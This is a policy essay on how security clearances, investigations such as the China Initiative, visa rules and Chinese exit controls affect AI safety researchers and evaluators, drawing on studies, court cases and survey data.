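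Some people want much tighter security at AI labs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that protecting superhuman AI from China would require security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and limits on their freedom to leave. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must take responsibility for the labs' security instead of leaving it to the companies. Members of Congress wrote a requirement for an "AI Security Playbook" into an intelligence bill, covering model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions. ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances, expects such measures to create a surge in demand for AI specialists who hold them, though it has a commercial interest in that outcome.

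Advocates of federal protection argue that a company can't be expected to resist a determined foreign intelligence service by itself, and that it has less reason to try than the public would like because much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people. Neither argument means that everyone needs a clearance. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends keeping copies of the weights in few places, reducing the number of people who can reach them, and hardening the software through which staff use a model so that they can't copy the model.

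These measures would affect interpretability researchers most, because they have to look inside a model. Well-designed software could let them run their experiments and take away the results without being able to take the weights. Building it would take engineering time, and some unusual experiments would become awkward, but a Chinese or Brazilian researcher could keep her project.

### A team of 40 evaluators

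The following example is illustrative, and every figure in it is invented except the waiting times. A company employs 40 people to run weapons and cyber tests. A new rule requires a Top Secret clearance for all 40 posts. Of the 40, 24 are US citizens. Three of them refuse to apply because they don't want the government going through their private lives. Of the 21 who do apply, two take other jobs while they wait and the government rejects one. The staff left are

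40 × (24/40) × (21/24) × (18/21) = 18

so the team loses more than half its people, and 16 of the 22 losses come from the citizenship requirement.

Over two years, the original team of 40 would have done 960 person-months of work (40 × 24). If nobody may run a test without a clearance and each clearance takes 243 days, or about eight months, then 18 people work for the remaining 16 months, for a total of 288 person-months. The table compares this with less strict versions of the rule, assuming that the company hires no replacements and, for simplicity, that the people who leave do so when the clearances arrive.

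| Version of the rule | Person-months of testing in two years | Share of the original 960 |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 posts, with immediate effect | 288 | 30% |
| The same, but clearances take 75 days | 387 | 40% |
| All 40 posts, but current staff keep working until the clearances arrive | 608 | 63% |
| Only 10 posts, with immediate effect | 880 | 92% |

In the last row, 18 people get clearances, which is more than enough to fill the 10 posts, and everybody else moves to tests that don't require a clearance. The team loses only the eight months when those 10 posts are empty.

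A narrow rule helps most. Quicker clearances help less because they do nothing for the 16 people who can't apply. The company could also hire people who already have clearances, but few of them would have spent years studying language models. The person-month figures weight all testers equally, so they all understate the loss if the team's only virologist is Canadian.

### What a clearance changes for a researcher

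People who get a clearance agree in writing never to disclose what they learn through it. Many cyber and weapons testers would also need access to intelligence sources and methods, and people with that access promise that for the rest of their lives they will submit anything they write on related subjects for government review. The CIA and some other agencies ask this of all their staff.

The courts strictly enforce promises to submit writing for government review before publication. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency. Although the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified, the Supreme Court ruled in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had to hand over his earnings from it. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from five former officials who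 complained that the review was slow and its standards vague.

An AI evaluator who works on classified tests for two years from age 28 may still have to send drafts to the US government for review at 58. The requirement could cover blog posts and conference talks as well as papers. The easiest way to avoid review is to write about something else, so the people who know most about dangerous capabilities would publish least about them.

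A clearance also separates researchers from colleagues who don't have one. Suppose an evaluator knows from a classified test that a friend's draft greatly underestimates a model's cyber skills. She can't explain the mistake, and even telling him to check the figure might reveal classified information. In 1944, secrecy similarly kept staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant from seeing their mistakes, but luckily Los Alamos sent Feynman to correct them.

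Classified work takes place in secure rooms without personal phones or ordinary internet access, and often with older tools. The White House acknowledged this in NSPM-11, which orders agencies to close the gap between the AI models available to the public and those available to national security staff. An evaluator who writes code with the newest models every day may find the move frustrating.

Clearance holders must report private foreign travel in advance, and they must also report close and continuing personal relationships with foreigners. These rules don't forbid a trip to a workshop in Singapore or a friendship with a co-author in Beijing, but each one adds an entry to a file that an adjudicator may read later. A careful person will start to wonder which trips are worth taking.

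Researchers have good reasons to accept a clearance and its restrictions. A cleared evaluator can learn what real attackers do, test models on problems that nobody can discuss in public, and warn officials who have the power to act. Some researchers will find that more useful than writing another paper. But they have to decide before they know what the secrets are, and they can't reverse the decision.

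### Whistleblowing when the evidence is classified

Safety researchers inside companies are often the first to know when a model is dangerous, and California protects some of those who report it. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. A danger counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. The law protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover an outside evaluator at a nonprofit. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an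 anonymous internal channel for reports.

A U.S. state can't authorize anyone to reveal classified federal information. Suppose an evaluator at an AI company learns in a classified test that a model can help people design a nuclear weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If she sends the results to the California attorney general, SB 53 may forbid her employer to fire her, but federal prosecutors could still charge her with giving classified information to someone not authorized to receive it. Her own manager may also lack the clearance to see the results.

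She can get round this if she picks the right "federal authority" under SB 53. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, can have staff with the necessary clearances. The main federal law for complaints about classified intelligence work, passed in 1998, lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies bring an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it and may pass it to the agency's head for delivery to Congress. But an urgent concern usually means a serious abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, and a private company's decision to release a risky model is not an intelligence activity. The statute also excludes differences of opinion on public policy, and the agency could say that a complaint about the NSA setting its danger threshold too high is one.

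SB 53 has a related gap because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A researcher who is worried about how an agency will use her company's model therefore can't rely on that part of the law, even if all her evidence is public.

Whistleblowers with clearances also have more to lose, because without a clearance they can't hold any job that requires one. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful complaint, but the official can usually cite one of the 13 guidelines, and because of *Egan* a court is unlikely to examine the reason closely. Company monitoring software that detects an employee copying files for a foreign government will also detect one collecting evidence for a complaint, and an "internal risk" team can't always tell the two apart.

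Congress could solve part of this by naming an inspector general to receive complaints about frontier models. The inspector general would have authority over tests done at private companies and staff cleared for both intelligence and nuclear information. Until then, an evaluator's safest course is to report misconduct without disclosing classified information. She can often report that her company ignored its published safety rules, skipped a test it had promised or misled the public about one, without revealing what any classified test found. She would need a lawyer to tell her what she can disclose, and the lawyer might need a clearance too.

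## Investigations and the chilling effect: the China Initiative

Most scientists never apply for a clearance, but police can investigate any of them. In November 2018 the US Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese economic espionage. It ran until February 2022 and reached well into universities. Because scientists' papers, grants and affiliations are recorded, economists and sociologists could estimate what happened to the many people who were never charged.

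### The program and its cases

In *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Thorp recounts that Sessions said Chinese espionage was increasing rapidly, and that the Justice Department counted universities among the targets. The department saw some link to China in about 60 percent of trade-secret theft cases, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). That share partly reflects where investigators were looking, but the government had grounds for concern. Chinese recruitment schemes such as Thousand Talents paid scientists abroad to take posts at Chinese institutions, and some recruits hid those posts from their American funders.

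The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had started its own inquiries three months earlier. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions who had come under investigation by July 2021. About 90 percent of the cases involved money or activities in China.

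The Justice Department never published a full list of its cases, so *MIT Technology Review* compiled one in December 2021. It found 77 cases against 148 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers theft of trade secrets, whether or not it is for a foreign government. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had allegedly hidden a Chinese post or grant from a federal agency. Research-integrity cases made up about half of the new cases in 2020. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, partly because some were hackers in China whom American courts could not reach.

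*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports about 150 academics under open investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges. Universities imposed most of the penalties. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists the NIH had asked about had lost their jobs, nearly all without a criminal charge.

### Gang Chen

Gang Chen, a naturalised American and former head of MIT's mechanical engineering department, studies how heat moves through materials. When he returned from China in January 2020, border officers at Boston's airport questioned him and took his electronic devices. FBI agents arrested him on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of fraud, of failing to report a foreign bank account and of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Energy Department when he applied for a grant. The US attorney in Boston told reporters that the case was about loyalty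 to China as well as greed.

Prosecutors also pointed to $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT, which paid for Chen's defence, replied that the money was for an agreement with MIT itself. In January 2022 the government dropped every charge after Energy Department officials told prosecutors that the grant application had not required Chen to list the affiliations, which prosecutors could have asked about before the arrest.

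By then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that he moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. The Justice Department ended the program on 23 February 2022, a month after dropping the case. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes the broader strategy against hostile states that replaced the program.

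### Fear and departures

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66 percent worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

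These figures are probably too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest, circulated the survey through Chinese-American professional societies, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The survey also had no comparison group, and 83 percent of respondents had been insulted outside work during the past year, when the pandemic had stirred up hostility to Chinese people generally. In an earlier survey that included other scientists, 51 percent of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of non-Chinese scientists.

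Xie and colleagues counted actual departures by searching a publication database for authors with Chinese surnames who started their careers in the United States and later published only from abroad. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain*, a summary of the version of their study published in 2023, reports 19,955 departures from 2010 to 2021 and a 75 percent rise after the China Initiative began. In 2021, 67 percent of those who left went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48 percent in 2010.

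The 75 percent sounds like the effect of the program, but departures were already rising quickly. The earlier draft by Xie and colleagues lists moves to China year by year:

| Year | Moves to China, all fields | Change over three years | Engineering and computer science only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 490 | | 85 |
| 2015 | 715 | +46% | 110 |
| 2018 | 1,062 | +49% | 196 |
| 2021 | 1,490 | +40% | 298 |

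The number of extra departures grew in each period, but the growth rate did not increase after 2018. Throughout these years, China was spending more on science and offering returning scientists money, prestige and good students. The pandemic makes 2020 and 2021 hard to interpret, since it delayed some moves and may have prompted others. The China Initiative probably pushed some people out, but without a comparison group, such as Indian scientists in America, we can't tell from these counts how many.

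### Output, grants and choice of subject

Jia and colleagues did use a comparison group. They followed 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Average yearly citations fell in both groups after 2018, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale the fall was 0.96 for the first group and 0.87 for the second, so the gap is

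(−0.96) − (−0.87) = −0.09

or about 9 percent. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues estimate that scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 percent fewer medical and life-science papers and that citations to their papers fell by about 10 percent.

The pandemic probably doesn't explain the drop, even though China closed its borders and many of its laboratories. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and leaving out papers about Covid made no difference. The drop was also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. But Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the papers lost citations because they were worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite them.

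Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that fear spread well beyond those universities. In interviews with 12 scientists, several said they would not start new projects with Chinese partners and had changed direction as a result. Two had lost NIH funding for years, and one of them had almost closed the laboratory.

Li and colleagues studied grants and choice of subject across the sciences and engineering. They matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal money a year than the comparison group. They also moved further from their usual subjects, as measured by comparing the journals cited in their new and earlier papers.

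Changing subject reduced the loss of funding on average, but didn't help early-career scientists, scientists of Asian descent or people in the most sensitive fields. Scientists who changed subject also received fewer citations, as one would expect of people who had left the subject they knew best. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second. The losses were concentrated in engineering, computing and the physical sciences. Some of those who stopped publishing may have taken jobs at technology companies, which were hiring heavily and publish less. The data on grants awarded also don't show whether agencies rejected more applications or scientists submitted fewer.

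*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest reason to doubt that the program itself was to blame. It compares researchers in America with Chinese names to similar researchers without them, using data that ended in 2019 and so excluded the pandemic. Output among those with Chinese names fell by 8 to 11 percent relative to the others, and they were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing altogether. But the decline started in 2016, two years before the program. It was also about as large among researchers with no Chinese co-authors, grants or previous addresses, whom investigators had little reason to suspect.

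Flynn and colleagues conclude that scientists were reacting to a hostile political climate more than to any particular policy. Students seem to have done the same. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and the drop was largest among graduates of the best universities. More of them went to other English-speaking countries, while enrolment at universities in China didn't rise. Applications from China fell sharply at one university in a Republican-leaning state but not at one in a Democratic-leaning state, though two universities are too few to prove much.

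A drop in the number of Chinese doctoral students would also have left some laboratories short of staff, which may explain part of the fall in output. Together, the studies are strong evidence that political pressure on Chinese scientists reduced American research. They don't show how much of the reduction came from the China Initiative, and a government that ended such a program but kept up the rhetoric might recover little of the lost research.

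### Coauthorship and the effect on China

Papers by Chinese and American co-authors became less common from 2019. *Changes in co-publication patterns* reports that China's collaboration with the United States fell more than its collaboration with the European Union, and that the fall began before the pandemic. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published by the Australian defence think tank ASPI, finds that the two countries' joint research on critical technologies also peaked in 2019, although the United States was still China's largest partner.

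*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied how the break affected scientists in China. It compared those who had worked closely with Americans and never with Europeans to those who had done the reverse. Both groups lived through the same Chinese lockdowns, so the pandemic is a weaker alternative explanation here than in the American studies. The scientists who had worked with Americans lost about 6 percent of their citations and published 9 percent fewer papers in leading journals. Their new co-authors were less accomplished than the ones they had lost.

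Wagner's bibliometric test seems to contradict this, because China's international share fell least in the fields closest to military use. But the test counts all foreign co-authors together, so the share doesn't change if a computer scientist in Beijing replaces a colleague at Stanford with one in Munich. The test would be more informative if it tracked each partner country separately and compared American co-authors with European ones within the same field, as Aghion and colleagues did across Chinese science.

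### The security benefit

The program's supporters can cite the conviction of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, but the government evidently didn't need the program to catch him. Belgian police arrested Xu at the FBI's request seven months before Sessions announced the program. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of plotting to steal aircraft-engine secrets from GE Aviation and other companies, and he received a 20-year sentence.

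There is much less evidence of trade secrets leaking from universities. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that the program had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets passing to China prematurely. His editorial argued for ending the program, but the charges support his claim, since most of the academic cases were about disclosure. Enforcing disclosure has some value, because a funder needs to know if a grantee has promised the same work to somebody else, and the inquiries did uncover some hidden contracts.

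Deterrence is the best remaining argument for the program. Some scientists may have turned down a Chinese contract, or kept an unpublished result to themselves, because they had read about an arrest. Neither prevented thefts nor abandoned collaborations leave a record. Researchers have estimated the abandoned collaborations, but the Justice Department never published an estimate of the thefts the program may have prevented.

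A strategist might also count the damage to Chinese science as a benefit, although Sessions did not state that as an aim. Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that China's output in leading journals would have been a fifth higher in 2021 without the loss of American co-authors. That output kept rising anyway. Jia and colleagues found that the fields in which American scientists suffered most grew more slowly in the United States as well as in China.

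### New investigations and automated checks

The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to create a successor to the China Initiative, but the Senate never voted on it. Lawyers say the investigations have come back anyway. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, on a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Some of his clients had had their homes searched or been stopped at the border, but most cases had not led to charges. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that civil-rights advocates think the administration has rebuilt the program without giving it a name.

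A defence lawyer sees only people who need a lawyer, and nobody has published a count of the investigations. But investigations that end without charges are the hardest for outsiders to assess. The China Initiative at least had a list of cases that journalists could check.

Funders now do much of the routine screening themselves. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 told agencies to standardise their disclosure rules, and in 2022 Congress barred members of "malign" foreign recruitment programs from federal research awards. Clear rules should ease the fear scientists mentioned most often in the survey, that they could commit a crime by filling in a form wrongly. The NIH has also tried to repair relations. *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH's director, acknowledging that government measures had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian American researchers.

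The Pentagon will use software to screen the academics it funds, including AI experts, for ties to China, according to Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*. Its inspector general had found that two people were overseeing foreign-influence checks on 27,000 research awards. Under the Pentagon's rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China isn't enough to lose an award. Officials have to weigh the applicant's outside funding and affiliations, and the software may get the timing or nature of a partnership wrong.

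David Cattler, who used to run the agency that investigates clearance applicants, told Sternstein that such tools should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent. That requires enough analysts. If the software wrongly flagged 2 percent of the awards (a hypothetical rate), it would produce 540 false alarms, and each of the two overseers would have to clear 270. A tired reviewer might accept the software's flags without checking them. Sternstein gives a Chinese professor who publishes AI safety studies as an example of someone the software should not mistake for a spy.

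### What applies to AI safety researchers

None of these studies measured AI safety researchers separately. The field is also too small for the same methods to work well, since a 2 percent fall in output among about 1,100 people would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

Losing federal funding would matter less to AI safety researchers than to life scientists. Companies and philanthropic foundations pay for much of AI safety research, so an interpretability researcher at Anthropic doesn't need a grant from the NIH or the Pentagon. She also never signs the grant forms on which prosecutors based most of their cases against professors. University groups that rely on federal agencies are more exposed, and they are also the most likely to publish with colleagues in Beijing.

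Private companies hold valuable trade secrets, so investigators have better reasons to investigate them than they had for most university laboratories, as Linwei Ding's theft from Google showed. But a company can dismiss an employee under suspicion within a day, while a tenured professor usually gets a hearing. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also be slower than MIT was to pay for an employee's defence.

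Fear may also lead company staff to work harder. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, who found that skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies put more effort into their work as tensions rose. An employer would see the extra effort, but not the conference an employee skipped or the email from a former classmate in Shanghai that she didn't answer.

So far most leading Chinese AI researchers have stayed in America. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that by 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities and 3 had moved elsewhere. Little more than 2 percent left each year, although those who went to China were among the most influential. High salaries and access to the best models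 probably kept many of the others in America, but both would matter less to researchers whose employers had denied them access to their models.

AI safety could be harmed more by researchers changing subject than by researchers leaving. When Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics, he stayed in American science, which lost only some of his expertise. If one of the few people who can test whether a model would help someone build weapons moves to a less sensitive subject, such as medical imaging, AI safety loses that person entirely. In the study by Li and colleagues, changing subject did not protect the funding of early-career scientists, and AI safety has many young researchers.

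## Visas, exit bans and the career choices of AI safety researchers

A researcher who comes under suspicion can move to another country instead of switching research topics. She needs permission to enter the new country and sometimes permission to leave her current one, and since 2025 both have become harder to get for people who work on AI.

### Where leading AI researchers train and work

Analysts usually count leading AI researchers by looking at who publishes at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. The think tank MacroPolo did this for 2019 and 2022, using the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. MacroPolo has since closed, but The Economist applied its method to 600 papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines those results with earlier figures from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and from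 Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

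The American share has nearly halved, but the conference has grown so much that the number of authors working in America still rose. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and roughly 5,300 in 2025, and the two samples averaged 3.9 and 6.6 authors per paper. If we count people once for each paper they wrote, the authors at American institutions numbered about

1,428 × 3.9 × 0.59 ≈ 3,300 in 2019

5,300 × 6.6 × 0.32 ≈ 11,200 in 2025

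The same calculation for China gives about 600 and 12,900. The Economist adds that NeurIPS data may overstate China's position, because Chinese universities reward conference papers and many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little.

Most Chinese researchers who had settled in America by 2019 stayed. At the departure rate the Carnegie Endowment found, half of them would still be in the country after 30 years even if nobody new came, so the number already there is a poor guide to whether America can still recruit. Recruitment seems to be weakening. More Chinese graduates stay at home, and of those who take a higher degree abroad, 28 percent had returned by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019.

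Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures movement directly, using a data firm's records of people outside China who publish AI research or build models. The net inflow of these people to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures appear to be monthly numbers averaged over 12 months, which would mean the yearly gain dropped from about 3,900 people to about 310. The country had 220,520 of these researchers and developers in 2025.

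Second-hand versions of these figures are often wrong. Stanford HAI's own summary states that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, but this seems to describe the net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. If arrivals stay at 1,000 a year while departures rise from 700 to 970, the net flow falls by 90 percent.

A page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "Version 3.0", is even less reliable. It carries MacroPolo's name and 2024 data, but MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish nothing new. According to the page, 72 percent of Chinese-educated AI researchers work in America, a figure Just Security repeated. The page also gives the share who worked in China in 2019 as 16 percent, while Sheehan and Zhuang, using the original data, give 37 percent.

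None of these trackers counts AI safety researchers separately. The AI Index sorts people into specialities such as computer vision and healthcare, but safety isn't among those it discusses. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in America in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security. The safety field probably also depends heavily on foreigners. It may depend less on China, because so many of its jobs are in San Francisco and London and its training programmes are in English, but nobody has published a count.

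### American visas

Since 2020 a US presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. In late May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling student visa interviews for about three weeks, then told applicants to make their social media profiles public. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", which he didn't define. In August President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Foreign students choosing a US doctoral programme that year had to guess which policy would apply when they needed a visa.

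In June 2025 Trump also barred most new visas for citizens of 12 countries, including Iran, which trains many engineers. An Iranian offered a place in an American alignment group could no longer take it up, regardless of her research subject or contacts.

Universities sometimes turn away foreign students before a visa officer considers their case. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions.

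Most employers hire foreign specialists on the H-1B visa. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for workers outside the country, to last a year unless he extended it. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* puts the earlier cost at $2,000 to $5,000. Students already in America could generally switch to an H-1B without the charge. Google can pay $100,000 for a researcher it badly wants, but a testing nonprofit with 30 staff would hesitate. The government also changed the annual H-1B lottery in early 2026 so that workers at the top wage level get four entries and those at the bottom get one. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the lottery but not from the charge.

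The administration defended both changes mainly as protection for American workers, so they are labour policy more than security policy. Their effect on a foreign evaluator would be much the same as that of a security policy. A researcher with a strong record can still apply for an O-1 visa, which has no lottery.

### British and Dutch screening

Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, people from most countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can do advanced study or research in artificial intelligence and other subjects that might help with weapons. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. *The Guardian* reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had refused 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, compared with 13 in 2016. Much of the rise probably came from the scheme's expansion in 2020 and 2021.

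A Chinese graduate who wanted to do a doctorate in interpretability at Oxford would probably need a certificate, while a Canadian would not. The certificate covers a particular project, so officials can consider what she plans to do. But they have only a short research statement to go on, and a proposal to study how models represent deception may look to them much like any other proposal about powerful models.

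In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Netherlands had unlawfully discriminated against Iranians by keeping them out of certain courses and nuclear sites. In April 2025 the government published a draft law under which officials would screen foreign researchers and master's students individually before they worked with specified sensitive technologies. Dutch universities objected to the delay and paperwork. The law's effect on AI safety would depend on which technologies it covered. Listing "artificial intelligence" without further detail would cover most of the field, while listing only military uses would cover very little of it.

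### China's travel approvals

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. On 28 September it reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, stresses that this is not a blanket ban and may not cover every family. China used to impose such limits mainly on heads of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some top academics.

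Officials became more worried after Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for $2 billion. In March, Chinese authorities reportedly stopped Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, according to *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from CISTEC, a Japanese export-control association. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

A new Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September lets officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on technology exports or imports in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can lose the right to travel for six months to three years after they return, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

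This regulation is a poor fit for the travel approvals, although several news reports treat it as their legal basis. A DeepSeek engineer who needs permission for a holiday hasn't broken any export rule. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, points out that the regulation creates no general duty to get approval before leaving. CISTEC reads it more broadly, as clear authority to stop anyone who might threaten national security. China's 2012 exit law already gave ministries a similar power and seems a likelier basis for the approvals. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how far the new rules go only once officials have used them.

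None of these reports mentions safety researchers, and the authorities may never contact the ones at Chinese universities. But someone who knows DeepSeek's unreleased models well enough to test them for dangerous abilities also has knowledge that Beijing wants to keep in China.

Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Suppose a Tsinghua graduate has offers from DeepSeek and from a doctoral programme in Toronto. Before 2026 she could have taken the job and moved abroad five years later. Now success at DeepSeek could prevent her from leaving, so if she values that option highly, she should go to Toronto first. Exit controls meant to keep experts in China might therefore lead some of the best young people to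 leave.

### The Soviet refuseniks

For decades, the Soviet Union required citizens to get permission to emigrate. Officials often refused scientists, many of them Jewish, saying they knew state secrets. Alexander Lerner, a leading researcher in control theory, applied to leave for Israel in 1971. He lost his post and was not allowed to leave until 1988.

Applying to leave the Soviet Union was risky because applicants needed a reference from their employer. Many lost their jobs as soon as they asked and then spent years unable to work in their field. Officials kept refusing applicants because of secrets they had once learned, even as those secrets grew old, and usually didn't name the secret or say when it would expire. In 1991, a Soviet law finally limited such refusals, generally to five years.

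The scientists who were refused exit visas tried to keep up with research by holding a weekly seminar in Moscow flats, which visiting foreign colleagues sometimes attended. The police arrested one of the hosts, Viktor Brailovsky, in 1980, and a court sent him into internal exile. Some younger people who hoped to emigrate avoided secret work or left it years before applying. The state kept Lerner's knowledge inside the country but got almost no science from him, and it gave others a reason to avoid the laboratories it cared about most.

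China's reported controls are much milder than the Soviet rules. They cover a limited list of people, who keep their jobs and can travel with official approval. But like the Soviet rules, they apparently have no published criteria or end date. AI knowledge becomes outdated faster than most military secrets, so ending the restrictions a year or two after someone leaves a company would still protect most of what Beijing wants to protect. It would also let young engineers know, before they take a job, when the restrictions would end.

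### What surveys of AI researchers found

The best surveys of AI researchers' preferences date from 2019 and are now out of date. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Skilled and Mobile* (2021). The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain and Canada. Respondents most often cited professional opportunities as an influence on their choice of country, ahead of lifestyle, politics and personal relationships. Just under half considered a country's immigration policy important. Only about one in six of the people invited responded.

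*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang et al., 2021) reports that respondents to the same survey overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics. They had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest. A strong majority wanted research institutions to review papers for possible harms before publication. This is some evidence that AI researchers will accept review, but they were asked about review by their own institutions and might not trust the NSA to do it.

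CSET also surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies in 2019. Fewer than a quarter viewed working on projects funded by the Defense Department negatively. The results suggest that most would at least consider government work and that a project's purpose matters to them. The sample was small, and opinions may have shifted since companies began selling frontier models to the Pentagon.

More recent figures are weaker evidence. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, mentions surveys in which as many as 75 percent of scientists were looking for opportunities abroad. That matches a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*. About 1,600 readers chose to answer it, just after the Trump administration had cut research budgets. Scientists who wanted to leave had more reason to respond, and they could say they were "considering" a move without committing to one. Nobody seems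 to have published a survey that asks AI safety researchers how clearances or nationality rules would affect their choice of job.

### Individual decisions

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had helped train Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 after less than a year. (Another researcher of the same name left OpenAI for Tencent.) In a blog post, he attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's public statements about China. The company had just tightened its ban on Chinese-owned customers and described China as an adversarial nation. Yao thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description, but he didn't feel he could stay. He said the rest was due to internal matters he couldn't discuss.

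No government rule forced Yao out, and he worked on making models more capable, so his case is only indirect evidence about safety researchers. It does show that a company can lose a Chinese employee solely because of what it says. Google, where he went next, may have been less affected by the political pressure or may just have talked about it less.

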